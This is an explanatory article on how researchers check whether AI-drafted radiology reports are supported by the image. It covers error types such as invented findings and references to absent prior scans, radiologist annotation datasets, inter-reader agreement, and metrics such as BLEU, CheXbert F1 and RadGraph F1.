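# Measuring whether AI-generated radiology reports are supported by the image

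## What does it mean for a report to be supported by the image?

A radiology report is a physician's written interpretation of a medical image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan. AI systems can now draft one directly from the image, and their developers offer them as a way to ease the workload of overstretched radiologists. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that imaging use among people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older Americans, rose by 85% between 2003 and 2016, while the number of practising radiologists in the country grew by 13%. Errors in the AI drafts are hard to spot because the writing is fluent, and a sentence about an enlarged heart reads the same whether or not the heart is enlarged. Researchers have therefore developed methods for checking the drafts, mostly for chest X-rays and, more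 recently, some for CT.

### The parts of a report

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format that most hospital reports resemble. The clinical information, often headed "indication", gives the patient's symptoms and the question the referring doctor wants answered. The "comparison" lists any earlier examinations the radiologist consulted. The "findings" describe what the image shows, and the "impression" gives the radiologist's conclusion, with a diagnosis where possible and a suggestion for follow-up where needed.

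Much of a report concerns things that are absent. "No pneumothorax" (no air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) is as much a finding as "small left pleural effusion" (a little fluid around the left lung). How many of these normal findings radiologists write down depends largely on local habit. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of six guidelines, found that only three recommended reporting normal findings. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, which produced a consensus template for cancer imaging, leaves clearly benign incidental findings to the radiologist's discretion. So two competent radiologists can write quite different reports on the same image without either being wrong.

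### How a model drafts one

The usual drafting system is a vision-language model, which connects an image encoder to a language model. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical design from Microsoft. The encoder cuts a 518-by-518-pixel chest X-ray into 1,369 small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small adapter network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the report one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the encoded image, any text in the prompt and the words already written. MAIRA-2 can also take a side view, the previous image and its report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections of the current report. Many other models work from a single image.

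Training adjusts the model to give high probability to each next word of a radiologist's report, given the image. This objective favours the radiologist's likely wording, whether it came from the image, the patient's chart or an earlier scan.

Most of the image-report pairs come from a few public collections. MIMIC-CXR, the standard one, holds 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 studies at one Boston hospital (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*). IU-Xray, also known as Open-I, is a smaller set from Indiana with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports, which researchers often reserve for testing models trained on other collections. CheXpert Plus pairs chest X-rays from Stanford with their reports and records the order of each patient's studies, so a model can also be given the earlier ones. PadChest-GR, drawn from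 a Spanish collection, links individual finding sentences to boxes drawn on the X-ray. CT-RATE is roughly the chest CT equivalent of MIMIC-CXR, with reports and labels for 18 kinds of abnormality.

### One draft, three questions

In an invented example, a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and writes: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." This is the reference report, which the generated report is compared against. A model given the same X-ray, and no earlier study, generates: "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Old right rib fracture. Cardiomegaly [an enlarged heart], unchanged from the prior study." The image does show an old rib fracture, which the radiologist did not mention.

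The first step in checking is to split each text into statements. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a method for comparing reports finding by finding, uses as its unit the smallest piece of a report that can have a clinical consequence. The generated report has four such units.

| Generated statement | True of the image? | Supported by the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| No pleural effusion | No, there is a small one on the left | No |
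| No pneumothorax | Yes | Yes |
| Old right rib fracture | Yes | No, the radiologist left it out |
| Cardiomegaly, unchanged from the prior study | No, the heart is normal and there is no prior study | No |

Faithfulness is whether each statement in the draft is true of the image, and two of the four statements are. Completeness is whether the draft includes everything visible in the image, and this draft omits the effusion. Agreement is whether the draft matches what the radiologist wrote, and only one statement does.

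Faithfulness and completeness pull against each other. A draft that consisted of "No pneumothorax" and nothing else would be perfectly faithful and nearly useless. At the other end, a model that mentions everything it might conceivably find will miss little and invent a lot. Fan and colleagues ran into this when they added a component that retrieves reports of similar-looking images. The model's recall of the reference's labelled findings rose from 49.0% to 54.7%, but its hallucination rate, as they measured it, rose too, from 41.5% to 46.0%. (Their full system, with two further components, brought the rate down to 39.1% and gave back part of the gain in recall.)

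What counts as missing also depends on the indication. Corbière and colleagues give the example of a CT scan ordered to look for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Omitting "no pulmonary embolism" from that report is critical because it answers the question the scan was ordered to answer, while omitting some other normal statement may only be a matter of style.

Agreement is the easiest of the three to compute, since a program needs only two texts, so researchers often use it in place of the other two. Bannur and colleagues describe the fraction of generated sentences that follow from the reference report as a measure of how truthful the model is. But it measures truth only to the extent that the reference is complete and correct, and in the rib fracture example it is not. On one of their test sets, somewhat over 70% of MAIRA-2's sentences followed from the reference,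 yet a thoracic radiologist who reviewed twenty of the drafts accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) without an edit. This difference is only a rough indication of the gap between agreement and truth, because twenty drafts is a small sample and finding a sentence acceptable is a looser test than checking that it follows from the reference.

A statement can also agree with the reference without being supported by the image. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the radiologist wrote that the hilar contours (the outlines of the vessels and airways at the root of each lung) were "also stable", and their model produced "Hilar contours are stable". The radiologist had presumably looked at an earlier scan. The model used only the current examination and retrieved reports on similar images, neither of which can show that this patient's chest has not changed, so its agreement with the radiologist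 was a coincidence.

### Ways a statement can lack support

The same X-ray illustrates the main faults. It shows a small left effusion, a normal heart and an old right rib fracture.

| Fault | Example for this X-ray |
|---|---|
| Invented abnormality | "Cardiomegaly" |
| Wrong side | "Small right pleural effusion" |
| Wrong place | "Old fracture of the right clavicle" |
| Wrong severity | "Large left pleural effusion" |
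| Invented measurement | "Effusion measuring 3.2 cm in depth", where the model had no means of measuring |
| Denied abnormality | "No pleural effusion" |
| Comparison with an absent scan | "Unchanged from the prior study" |

Only the first of these is a false finding in the plain sense that the reported abnormality does not exist. In the wrong-side example, the effusion is real, but the report places it on the right instead of the left. A crude comparison would count this as two errors, an invented right effusion and an omitted left one. RadMatch pairs the two statements first and then records a single error of laterality. It likewise records a denied abnormality as one error, a reversal of status. In all, it grades ten attributes of a matched finding. Besides those in the table, they include the diagnosis itself and the degree of certainty, since "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" may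 lead to different treatment.

Invented abnormalities seem to be the most common fault, at least for general-purpose models. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three kinds of request about 856 MIMIC-CXR images and counted 44,888 errors. Half were fabricated findings and 30% were omissions. Errors in severity (1,888), invented detail (1,311) and side or place (1,299) were far fewer, though these counts exclude GPT-5.1. Some of the "fabrications" may be real findings that the radiologist didn't report, like the rib fracture in the example, because the models' answers were checked against radiologists' reports and labels extracted from them. One of the requests also asked for a list of possible diagnoses, which invites speculation. The balance of errors differed sharply between models. GPT-5.1 fabricated about three findings for each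 one it omitted, while BiomedCLIP, which picks labels from a fixed list instead of writing prose, omitted more than it fabricated.

Wang and Li call all of these errors hallucinations, omissions included, and find them in 62% to 82% of outputs, depending on the model. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, report rates between 0.3% and 17.4%. The two studies test different models, but they also define hallucination differently. Lim and colleagues count only information that a single frontal X-ray could not have provided: a side view, the patient's history, a measurement, an earlier scan. They would class an invented effusion as an ordinary misreading. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) describes another scheme, from nuclear medicine, that separates contradictions of anatomical truth from departures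 from the particular input. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) replaces the word with the awkward but accurate "automated report-label discordance", because comparing labels from two reports does not involve examining the image. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors it counts and what the reports were checked against.

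### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Of these faults, the reference to a non-existent earlier scan has the clearest cause. Radiologists are supposed to compare new scans with earlier ones. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "interval" and found at least one of them in 76.3% of the reports. This slightly overstates how many reports make comparisons, because phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine" contain a keyword but don't refer to an earlier scan. A model that is trained on these reports but receives only the current image learns to include comparisons without being able to learn when they are warranted.

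Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove references to earlier studies from the training text. They edited 103 reports by hand, trained a classifier on the result to mark each word for keeping or removal, and ran it over 226,759 reports. Keyword occurrences fell from 259,376 to 82,074. They then used the cleaned text to retrain an existing system that assembles its drafts from stored reports or sentences. Its scores rose slightly on a test set from which a radiologist and two medical students had removed references to earlier studies. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, went from 0.2292 to 0.2351.

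Deleting comparisons with earlier scans does not always leave a usable sentence. "Heart size is stable" has to be replaced with a statement of how large the heart is now, which a program that only deletes words cannot write. Sometimes the program left a fragment, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, raise a larger objection, that a model trained without comparisons cannot make a valid one when an earlier scan is available. They leave the training unchanged and adjust the model's internal activity while it writes, pushing it away from the direction associated with historical language. On MIMIC-CXR, this lowered a classifier's average score for such language by about a fifth, from 0.2373 to 0.1889. They also warn that a false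 "stable" can delay needed treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures.

Giving the model the earlier study during training appears to work better. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without earlier studies, it mentioned comparisons at close to the dataset's background rate of about 75%. The version trained with them mentioned comparisons far less often when the earlier study was withheld at test time. It had in effect learned to link such mentions to the presence of an earlier study. Side views followed the same pattern. The model trained without them referred to a side view in roughly 36% of reports, while the model trained with them did so in 5.1% when it was given none.

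Models still describe change over time when they have no earlier image to compare. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, on single images and found such wording in 22.9% of its findings sections and 43.8% of its impressions. Training with indications and earlier studies cut these rates to 10.7% and 25.8%, again with no such context at test time. The list of words they searched for includes "increased", which can describe a dense patch of lung without any comparison, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. For Fan and colleagues (2026), physicians read reports on 22 local X-rays and found unsupported comparisons in 20 of the baseline model's reports and 9 of the new model's. Lim and colleagues tested five models without earlier images. MAIRA-2 most often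 produced content that a frontal X-ray could not supply, in 17.4% of readings, compared with 0.3% for the commercial system AIRead. Two of the study's authors hold shares in AIRead's maker, although the author who ran the analysis has no tie to the company. The evidence is weaker for large general-purpose models. None of Wang and Li's eight error types is specific to absent scans, and they checked GPT-5.1 for only two of the eight, fabrication and omission.

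### Precision, recall, F1 and tau_b

Precision and recall are two of the four measures that recur in the literature on checking reports. Precision is the share of the generated statements that the chosen standard supports. Recall is the share of the standard's statements that the generated report conveys. In the example, with the reference as the standard, only "No pneumothorax" is supported, so precision is 1/4, or 0.25. The reference contains three statements and the draft conveys only that one, so recall is 1/3, or 0.33.

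F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the example, F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.33 / 0.58, or about 0.29. The same draft scores higher when judged against the image instead of the reference. Two of its four statements are true, so precision doubles to 0.50. If the full list of things worth saying about the image is the effusion, the absent pneumothorax, the normal heart and the rib fracture, the draft conveys two of the four, so recall and F1 are also 0.50. Scored against the reference, the one-line report "No pneumothorax" gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50, well above the 0.29 for the longer draft, which contains the same sentence.

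Published precision figures also depend on how a method handles findings that the reference report doesn't mention. RadMatch treats them as absent, so a rib fracture that appears only in the generated report counts as an error. However, it excludes statements of normal findings from the calculation if they have no counterpart in the reference.

Kendall's tau_b answers a different need. It compares two rankings, and researchers use it to test whether an automatic score puts reports in the same order as a radiologist does. The calculation goes through every pair of reports. A pair is concordant if both scores put the same report ahead and discordant if they disagree. Then

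tau_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁) × (N − T₂))

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that each score leaves tied. The result runs from −1, for reversed order, to 1, for identical order.

Suppose a radiologist counts 0, 1, 1 and 3 errors in four drafts, and a program counts 1, 0, 2 and 3. Of the six pairs of drafts, one is discordant because the program reverses the order of the first two drafts, and one is tied because the radiologist counts the same number of errors in the second and third. The other four pairs are concordant. So tau_b is (4 − 1) / √(5 × 6), or about 0.55. It depends only on the order of the counts, so it would still be 0.55 if the program had counted 10, 0, 20 and 30 errors.

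## How do radiologists mark errors in a generated report?

Error counts like the ones in the tau_b example come from annotation studies, in which a few radiologists read a set of drafts and record the errors in each. The most important difference between these studies is what the radiologists compare the draft with. Most give them another radiologist's report, and a few give them the image.

### Marking one draft

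*Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset whose text-comparison design several later datasets copy. A radiologist opens a survey page with the reference report at the top and four candidate reports below it, in random order and with their sources hidden. The radiologist compares each candidate with the reference, without reading the X-ray, and enters the number of errors of each of six kinds.

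The table applies these categories to the invented draft from the previous section: "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Old right rib fracture. Cardiomegaly, unchanged from the prior study." The reference report was "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal."

| ReXVal category | Errors in the invented draft |
|---|---|
| False finding | "Old right rib fracture"; "Cardiomegaly" |
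| Omitted finding | The left pleural effusion |
| Wrong location | None |
| Wrong severity | None |
| Comparison that the reference does not make | "Unchanged from the prior study" |
| Omitted comparison describing a change | None |

ReXVal has no category for denying a finding, so a reader would probably count the draft's denial of the effusion as an omission.

The radiologist also sorts the errors in each category into clinically significant and insignificant ones, so the record for one candidate report is twelve numbers. The record doesn't include the sentences that contain the errors, so someone using the data can learn that a radiologist found two false findings in a candidate, but not which two. Six radiologists, all co-investigators on the study, marked 200 candidates, and researchers who use the set usually average the radiologists' counts.

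The invented draft has four errors by this method, including the rib fracture, even though the fracture is real. An annotator who marks it as a false finding has followed the instructions correctly. A study that compares report texts therefore measures agreement with another radiologist, not faithfulness to the image.

### Reading the draft against the image

Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had two radiologists look at the X-rays themselves. The readers also had the reason for the examination, the original findings section and the drafts, all of which MedGemma had written. Their instructions were to judge every report against the images and not to assume that the original was right. (They found nearly a third of the originals unacceptable.)

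The CLARITY rubric divides a report by topic instead of by statement. It has 12 categories: diaphragm, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, mediastinum, heart silhouette, cardiopulmonary congestion, pneumonia, lung opacity, bones, soft tissue, abdomen and foreign material. The reader labels each category for relevance (relevant or irrelevant) and accuracy (correct, incorrect or missing). A report is admissible if every category labeled relevant is also labeled correct. A draft that leaves out an old rib fracture can still be admissible, because the reader can label the bones "missing" but "irrelevant".

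For the invented draft, a CLARITY reader would label the bones correct, since the fracture is there. The reader would label both the effusion and the heart incorrect, and presumably relevant, so the draft would fail. Of the 970 real drafts, 39.4% passed.

This design comes much closer to measuring faithfulness, but it has limitations. Admissibility combines false statements with omissions, so measuring faithfulness alone requires the "incorrect" labels. Each label covers a whole topic, so a draft with one true and one false statement about lung opacities gets a single label for both. None of the 12 categories covers comparisons with earlier scans, so the phrase "unchanged from the prior study" would have to be marked as an error under heart silhouette or left unmarked.

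Reading images is also slow. Kontogeorgis and colleagues had drafts for 293 studies, and in the time available the radiologists finished 97 of them, with ten drafts each. These 97 were not a random sample. The radiologists could see the original findings while they graded, which may have biased them towards the original wording. Each report has one set of 24 labels, and the paper gives no figure for how often the two radiologists would have agreed.

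### Who or what wrote the drafts

ReXVal is for testing automatic scores, and its candidates are real radiologists' reports about other patients rather than model output. Yu and colleagues picked 50 studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set. For each study, they searched the training set for the report that scored highest against the reference on each of four automatic similarity measures. The candidates resemble the references closely enough for a reader to identify individual errors, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the set may not represent drafts that differ a lot from the reference. It also can't be used to measure how faithful any model is, because no model was given these patients' images.

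Later datasets use drafts from actual models. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses drafts that a model called M2Tr wrote for X-rays in the IU-Xray collection. Its 80 abnormal and 20 normal cases were sampled from drafts with low, middling and high automatic scores. Two radiologists compared the drafts with the reference reports, without seeing the images. They used ReXVal's six error categories and two new ones, for uncertainty that the draft adds and uncertainty that it omits.

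RadEvalX used a more orderly procedure than ReXVal. Each radiologist first listed the abnormal findings in the reference and sorted them into significant and insignificant (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2023, *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation*). They then compared the list with the draft, counted the errors in each category and discussed each report until they agreed. The published data contain only these agreed counts, so nobody can calculate from them how much the two readers initially disagreed. They apparently disagreed a fair amount, because Calamida and colleagues list as a limitation that different radiologists often gave different scores.

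RadEvalExpert, introduced in *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is the largest of these sets. It has 208 reference texts (148 findings sections and 60 impressions). Three models each drafted a version of every text, giving 624 candidates. Two were the chest X-ray models MAIRA-2 and CheXagent, and the third came from the makers of CheXpert Plus. Radiologists marked ReXVal's six kinds of error plus a seventh for inarticulate or ungrammatical writing, which has no bearing on faithfulness because a badly written sentence can still be true.

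*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadPref, which adds an overall grade. Three cardiothoracic radiologists compared two candidate reports with each of 100 reference reports and rated every candidate from 1 ("completely wrong or clinically dangerous") to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). They also marked false findings, missing findings and errors in the attributes of a finding, such as its location or size. Baharoon and colleagues list several sources for the candidates, including MedGemma drafts, randomly chosen reports, similar reports and reports that a language model had edited, but Corbière and colleagues, who worked with the released data, found that every pair consists of one MedGemma draft and one text written by a GPT model.

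| Set | Candidates | Source of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200, chest X-ray | Other patients' reports |
| RadEvalX | 100, chest X-ray | M2Tr |
| RadEvalExpert | 624, chest X-ray | CheXagent, the CheXpert Plus model, MAIRA-2 |
| RadPref | 200, chest X-ray | MedGemma and a GPT model, in the released data |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300, chest and abdominal CT | Reference reports with planted errors |

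What the readers find depends heavily on where the candidate reports come from. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch on three of these sets to measure how many of the most serious findings in the reference reports (those that RadMatch classes as critical or urgent) the candidates conveyed. The share was 42% for the ReXVal candidates, 90% for the edited reports in MetricEval-BodyCT, and 20% for the drafts in RadEvalExpert, which models had written from images.

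### Planting errors on purpose

Some researchers insert errors into correct reports, which costs little and lets them control the number and type of errors. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for most of MIMIC-CXR in *ReXErr-v1*. They had GPT-4o insert three errors into each report, one from each of three groups that together cover 12 types. Errors in the first group add false content, such as a medical device that isn't there. Those in the second change an existing detail, such as a location, a severity or a measurement. Those in the third spoil the language with a typo, a wrong homophone, a repetition or a contradiction. A second language model then labelled each sentence as correct, wrong or neutral.

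A clinician who checked 100 of the altered reports judged 17 implausible. Some sentences are also paired with the wrong original, and some reports lack their intended errors. Rao and colleagues advise against using the set as the sole benchmark for a system. Its use for measuring faithfulness is further limited because a third of the intended errors are linguistic, and a typo or a repetition doesn't make a statement false.

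In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a radiology resident deliberately inserted errors into 100 X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI reports. Senior radiologists then decided together which errors to keep, leaving 397. Another 20 reports had no errors.

Sets like these can show whether a checking program notices a known contradiction, but not how often a model contradicts an image, because the researchers chose how often the errors occur. Some schemes also define familiar words more narrowly than usual. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, an "omission" is a finding that appears in the findings section but not in the impression, or the reverse. A fracture missing from the whole report doesn't count, since nobody could detect it from the text.

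MetricEval-BodyCT shows how radiologists mark planted errors, all of which were meant to be clinically significant. Corbière and colleagues took 100 CT reports, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write three altered versions of each. The three versions of each report shared one writing style and differed only in their errors, with zero to seven per version.

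Two of four radiologists compared each version with the original without knowing what the model had changed. They recorded each error's category and whether it was significant, and for 94.5% of errors they also recorded the line where it occurred. These records are more informative than a count because another person can check the decision against the line.

The radiologists recorded 1,582 errors over 600 readings. Invented findings made up 57%, errors of certainty 14% and omissions 9%. The number they recorded rose steadily with the number planted, averaging 70 to 84% of it. In 32 readings of versions with no planted errors, they recorded only three errors, none of them significant.

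But the radiologists rated only 29% of all the errors significant. The figure was the same for invented findings, which Corbière and colleagues suggest is because an added finding is often benign. A language model told to plant a serious error can evidently produce one that most radiologists would consider insignificant. Artificial test sets that label errors only by what the model was told to plant may therefore overstate how much those errors matter.

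### How far readers agree

The table gives the published agreement between radiologists as Kendall's tau_b. The ReXVal figure comes from the developers of GREEN, a language model that counts errors in reports. Corbière and colleagues cite that figure and calculated the figures for the other two sets themselves.

| Set | All errors | Significant errors only |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 0.81 | Not given |
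| RadPref | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Readers agree more on the total number of errors than on the number of significant ones in the two sets that have figures for both. The gap is very wide for the CT reports.

This is partly because the two judgements need different information. A reader in these studies can decide whether a draft contains an error just by comparing two texts, and if one mentions a gallstone and the other doesn't, there is little room for disagreement. To decide whether the error matters, the reader has to predict whether the referring doctor would order another scan, start a treatment or ignore the sentence. That depends on the patient's age, symptoms and history, and on how cautious the reader is. Baharoon and colleagues give the example of calcium in the wall of the aorta, which is expected in a 75-year-old but may call for action in a 25-year-old.

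Some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.40 probably also comes from how the errors are counted, and not from a deep difference of opinion about medicine. Suppose two readers find the same three errors in a draft, and one calls two of them significant while the other calls none significant. Both totals are three, but the significant counts are two and zero. Significant errors are also rare in MetricEval-BodyCT, at about 0.8 per reading, so changing a single decision can reverse the order of two drafts. The totals vary much more, because the planted errors range from none to seven.

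The smaller gap in RadPref may come from its readers, who were all chest specialists, or from the simpler images, or from its more detailed scale. MetricEval-BodyCT asks only whether an error would change the patient's management or follow-up. RadPref sorts false and missing findings into four levels, for which Baharoon and colleagues wrote guidelines with cardiothoracic radiologists, adapting a framework from *ReFiSco*, an earlier set of expert evaluations:

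- **Urgent:** needs immediate action, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that is compressing the heart and lungs).
- **Actionable but not urgent:** changes the patient's care, such as a nodule or a moderate effusion.
- **Not actionable:** worth recording but of little consequence, such as an extra rib in the neck.
- **Expected or benign:** for example, ordinary wear in an older person's spine.

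The guidelines also cover errors of detail. Naming the wrong lung is a significant error, while writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe is negligible. A measurement error is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule under 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger one. Nobody has tested whether rules like these are the reason readers agree more closely, and the two sets differ in many other ways.

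The better agreement on totals helps in measuring faithfulness, because a false statement about a worn spine is unsupported whether or not it would affect treatment. However, the totals still include omissions and depend on the reference.

Agreement also varies with the kind of error. In MetricEval-BodyCT it was 0.82 for invented findings and for measurements, 0.66 for omissions, 0.58 for severity and 0.48 for how a finding is characterised. Readers seem to agree most when the answer is a number or a yes or no, and less when they have to judge whether two descriptions are close enough. The figure for comparisons with earlier scans, 0.42, comes from only eight studies and is too uncertain to interpret.

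### Missing reasons

ReXVal's six radiologists agreed closely on the total number of errors but disagreed a good deal on the number of each kind. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared each pair of radiologists on each kind of error using Pearson's correlation, which measures how nearly two sets of numbers follow a straight line and runs from −1 to 1. They did this separately for four groups of candidates, one for each similarity measure that Yu and colleagues had used to find them. The table shows the lowest and highest of the four groups' averages.

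| Kind of error | Significant | Insignificant |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Omitted finding | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.31 |
| Comparison that the reference does not make | 0.12 to 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Omitted comparison describing a change | 0.12 to 0.41 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

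None of these correlations is high, and for insignificant errors some are no better than chance. They aren't directly comparable with the 0.81, which is a different statistic, but there are good reasons for them to be lower. Two readers may notice the same discrepancy and record it differently. For example, one may count an effusion on the wrong side as one error and the other as two. Most drafts also have no errors in a given category, so a few stray marks have a large effect on the correlation.

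Li and colleagues conclude that closely matching ReXVal's annotations is not enough to show that an automatic score is clinically sound. They also object that ReXVal's categories omit several things doctors care about, such as sizes, expressions of uncertainty and contradictions within a report. Their main complaint is that the radiologists recorded which errors they considered significant but not why. When two readers differ, nobody can tell whether one overlooked something or they disagree about the medicine.

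Li and colleagues' own dataset pairs original reports with rewritten versions and labels each change with its type, its significance and the reason for that judgement. Changing a "mildly enlarged" heart to a "severely enlarged" one is labelled significant, while changing "severe" enlargement to "moderate-to-severe" is not. Changing a 3 cm mass to an 8 cm mass is significant, but placing the tip of a breathing tube 0.9 cm instead of 1 cm from the fork of the windpipe is not. Most radiologists would probably accept these labels, because the examples are far from the borderline. The change from a "possible" infiltrate (a hazy patch in the lung) to one that is "likely present" is harder to judge, and the dataset labels it insignificant. A radiologist who thinks that "likely" would prompt antibiotics and "possible" would not could reasonably disagree, and could use the written explanation to say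 exactly where.

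## What do word-overlap and label-matching scores measure?

Radiologists can't read every draft in a large test. The test set of ReXGradient-160K, a chest X-ray collection from 79 US sites, for example, has 10,000 studies, according to Xu and colleagues. Researchers therefore rely mostly on programs. The older programs all compute reference-based metrics, which compare the draft with the reference report, so at best they measure agreement between the two.

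### Shared words

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the draft's word sequences also occur in the reference. Yu and colleagues use a version called BLEU-2, which counts single words and adjacent pairs:

BLEU-2 = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of the draft's words that appear in the reference, and p₂ is the same share for pairs of consecutive words. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the draft is at least as long as the reference and below 1 if it is shorter, so a model can't get a high score by writing only a few words that are likely to match.

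In the running example, the reference is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." The draft is "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Old right rib fracture. Cardiomegaly, unchanged from the prior study." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, four of the draft's 15 words match: "pleural", "effusion", "pneumothorax" and one "no". The other "no" doesn't count because the reference has only one. Three of the draft's 14 pairs of adjacent words match: "pleural effusion", "no pneumothorax" and "effusion no", which runs across a full stop. BLEU-2 is therefore √(4/15 × 3/14), or about 0.24.

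ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. In this example, it is "pleural effusion no pneumothorax", which is four words long. Precision is 4/15, recall is 4/10, and F1 is 0.32. Two of the four words come from "No pleural effusion", the statement that contradicts the reference.

### Fourteen labels

CheXbert is a language model that reads a chest X-ray report and labels 14 observations as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Thirteen are things like pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and fracture, and the last is "no finding". CheXbert F1 compares the labels of the two reports, usually counting only the observations marked present:

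F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of labels present in both reports, FP the number present only in the draft, and FN the number present only in the reference. The reference has one label present, pleural effusion, and the draft has two, fracture and cardiomegaly. So TP is 0, FP is 2, FN is 1, and F1 is 0. Both reports state "No pneumothorax", but this agreement doesn't affect F1 because TP, FP, and FN exclude labels absent from both reports.

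Three more drafts for the same X-ray show how differently the two approaches behave. The label scores assume that CheXbert reads each draft correctly.

| Draft | Fault | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." | Denies the effusion | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." | Wrong size and side | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1 |
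| "Minor fluid around the left lung. Pneumothorax absent. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged." | None | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |

Changing "small" to "no" reverses the only abnormal finding in the report, but nine of the ten words still match. The correct paraphrase shares no word pair with the reference and gets a BLEU-2 of zero. Label F1 scores both drafts correctly, but it also gives a full score to a draft that describes an effusion of the wrong size on the wrong side, because none of the 14 labels records size or side. It also weights every label equally, so a false pneumothorax lowers the score no more than a false old fracture.

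The ReXVal annotations contain evidence of the same weaknesses, because radiologists counted the errors that remained in candidate reports selected using each score. Candidates selected using CheXbert similarity, which is related to label F1, averaged 0.23 location errors, about twice the 0.11 for those selected using BLEU. Candidates selected using BLEU averaged 0.81 false findings, compared with 0.43 for those selected using RadGraph F1, a score based on extracted findings.

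Tran and colleagues point out that some papers calculate label scores from all 14 observations and others from only five (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion), and that some report micro-averages and others macro-averages. A micro-average pools the counts for all labels, so common findings dominate it. A macro-average is the mean of the labels' separate F1 scores, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. The labeller can also be wrong. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, which describes a Chinese reporting model, reports that CheXbert performed unevenly on the study's own dataset and that a second labeller was built to use alongside it.

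### Similar words and linked findings

BERTScore is an attempt to give credit for paraphrases. A language model converts every word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the program measures how similar each word is to each word in the other report, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Then

recall = the average, over the reference's words, of the best similarity to any word in the draft

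precision = the average, over the draft's words, of the best similarity to any word in the reference

and BERTScore is their F1. A review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which can score high despite sharing little wording. But "small left pleural effusion" and "no left pleural effusion" will also score high, since three of the four words have near-perfect partners. The average gives the word that reverses the meaning about as much weight as any other.

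RadGraph F1 comes closer to comparing statements. A program extracts entities from each report and labels each one as anatomy ("pleural") or as an observation ("effusion") that is present, absent or uncertain. It also extracts relations, such as an effusion being located at the pleura. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the score as the average of two F1s, one for matching entities and one for matching relations. Entities match only if they have the same text and type.

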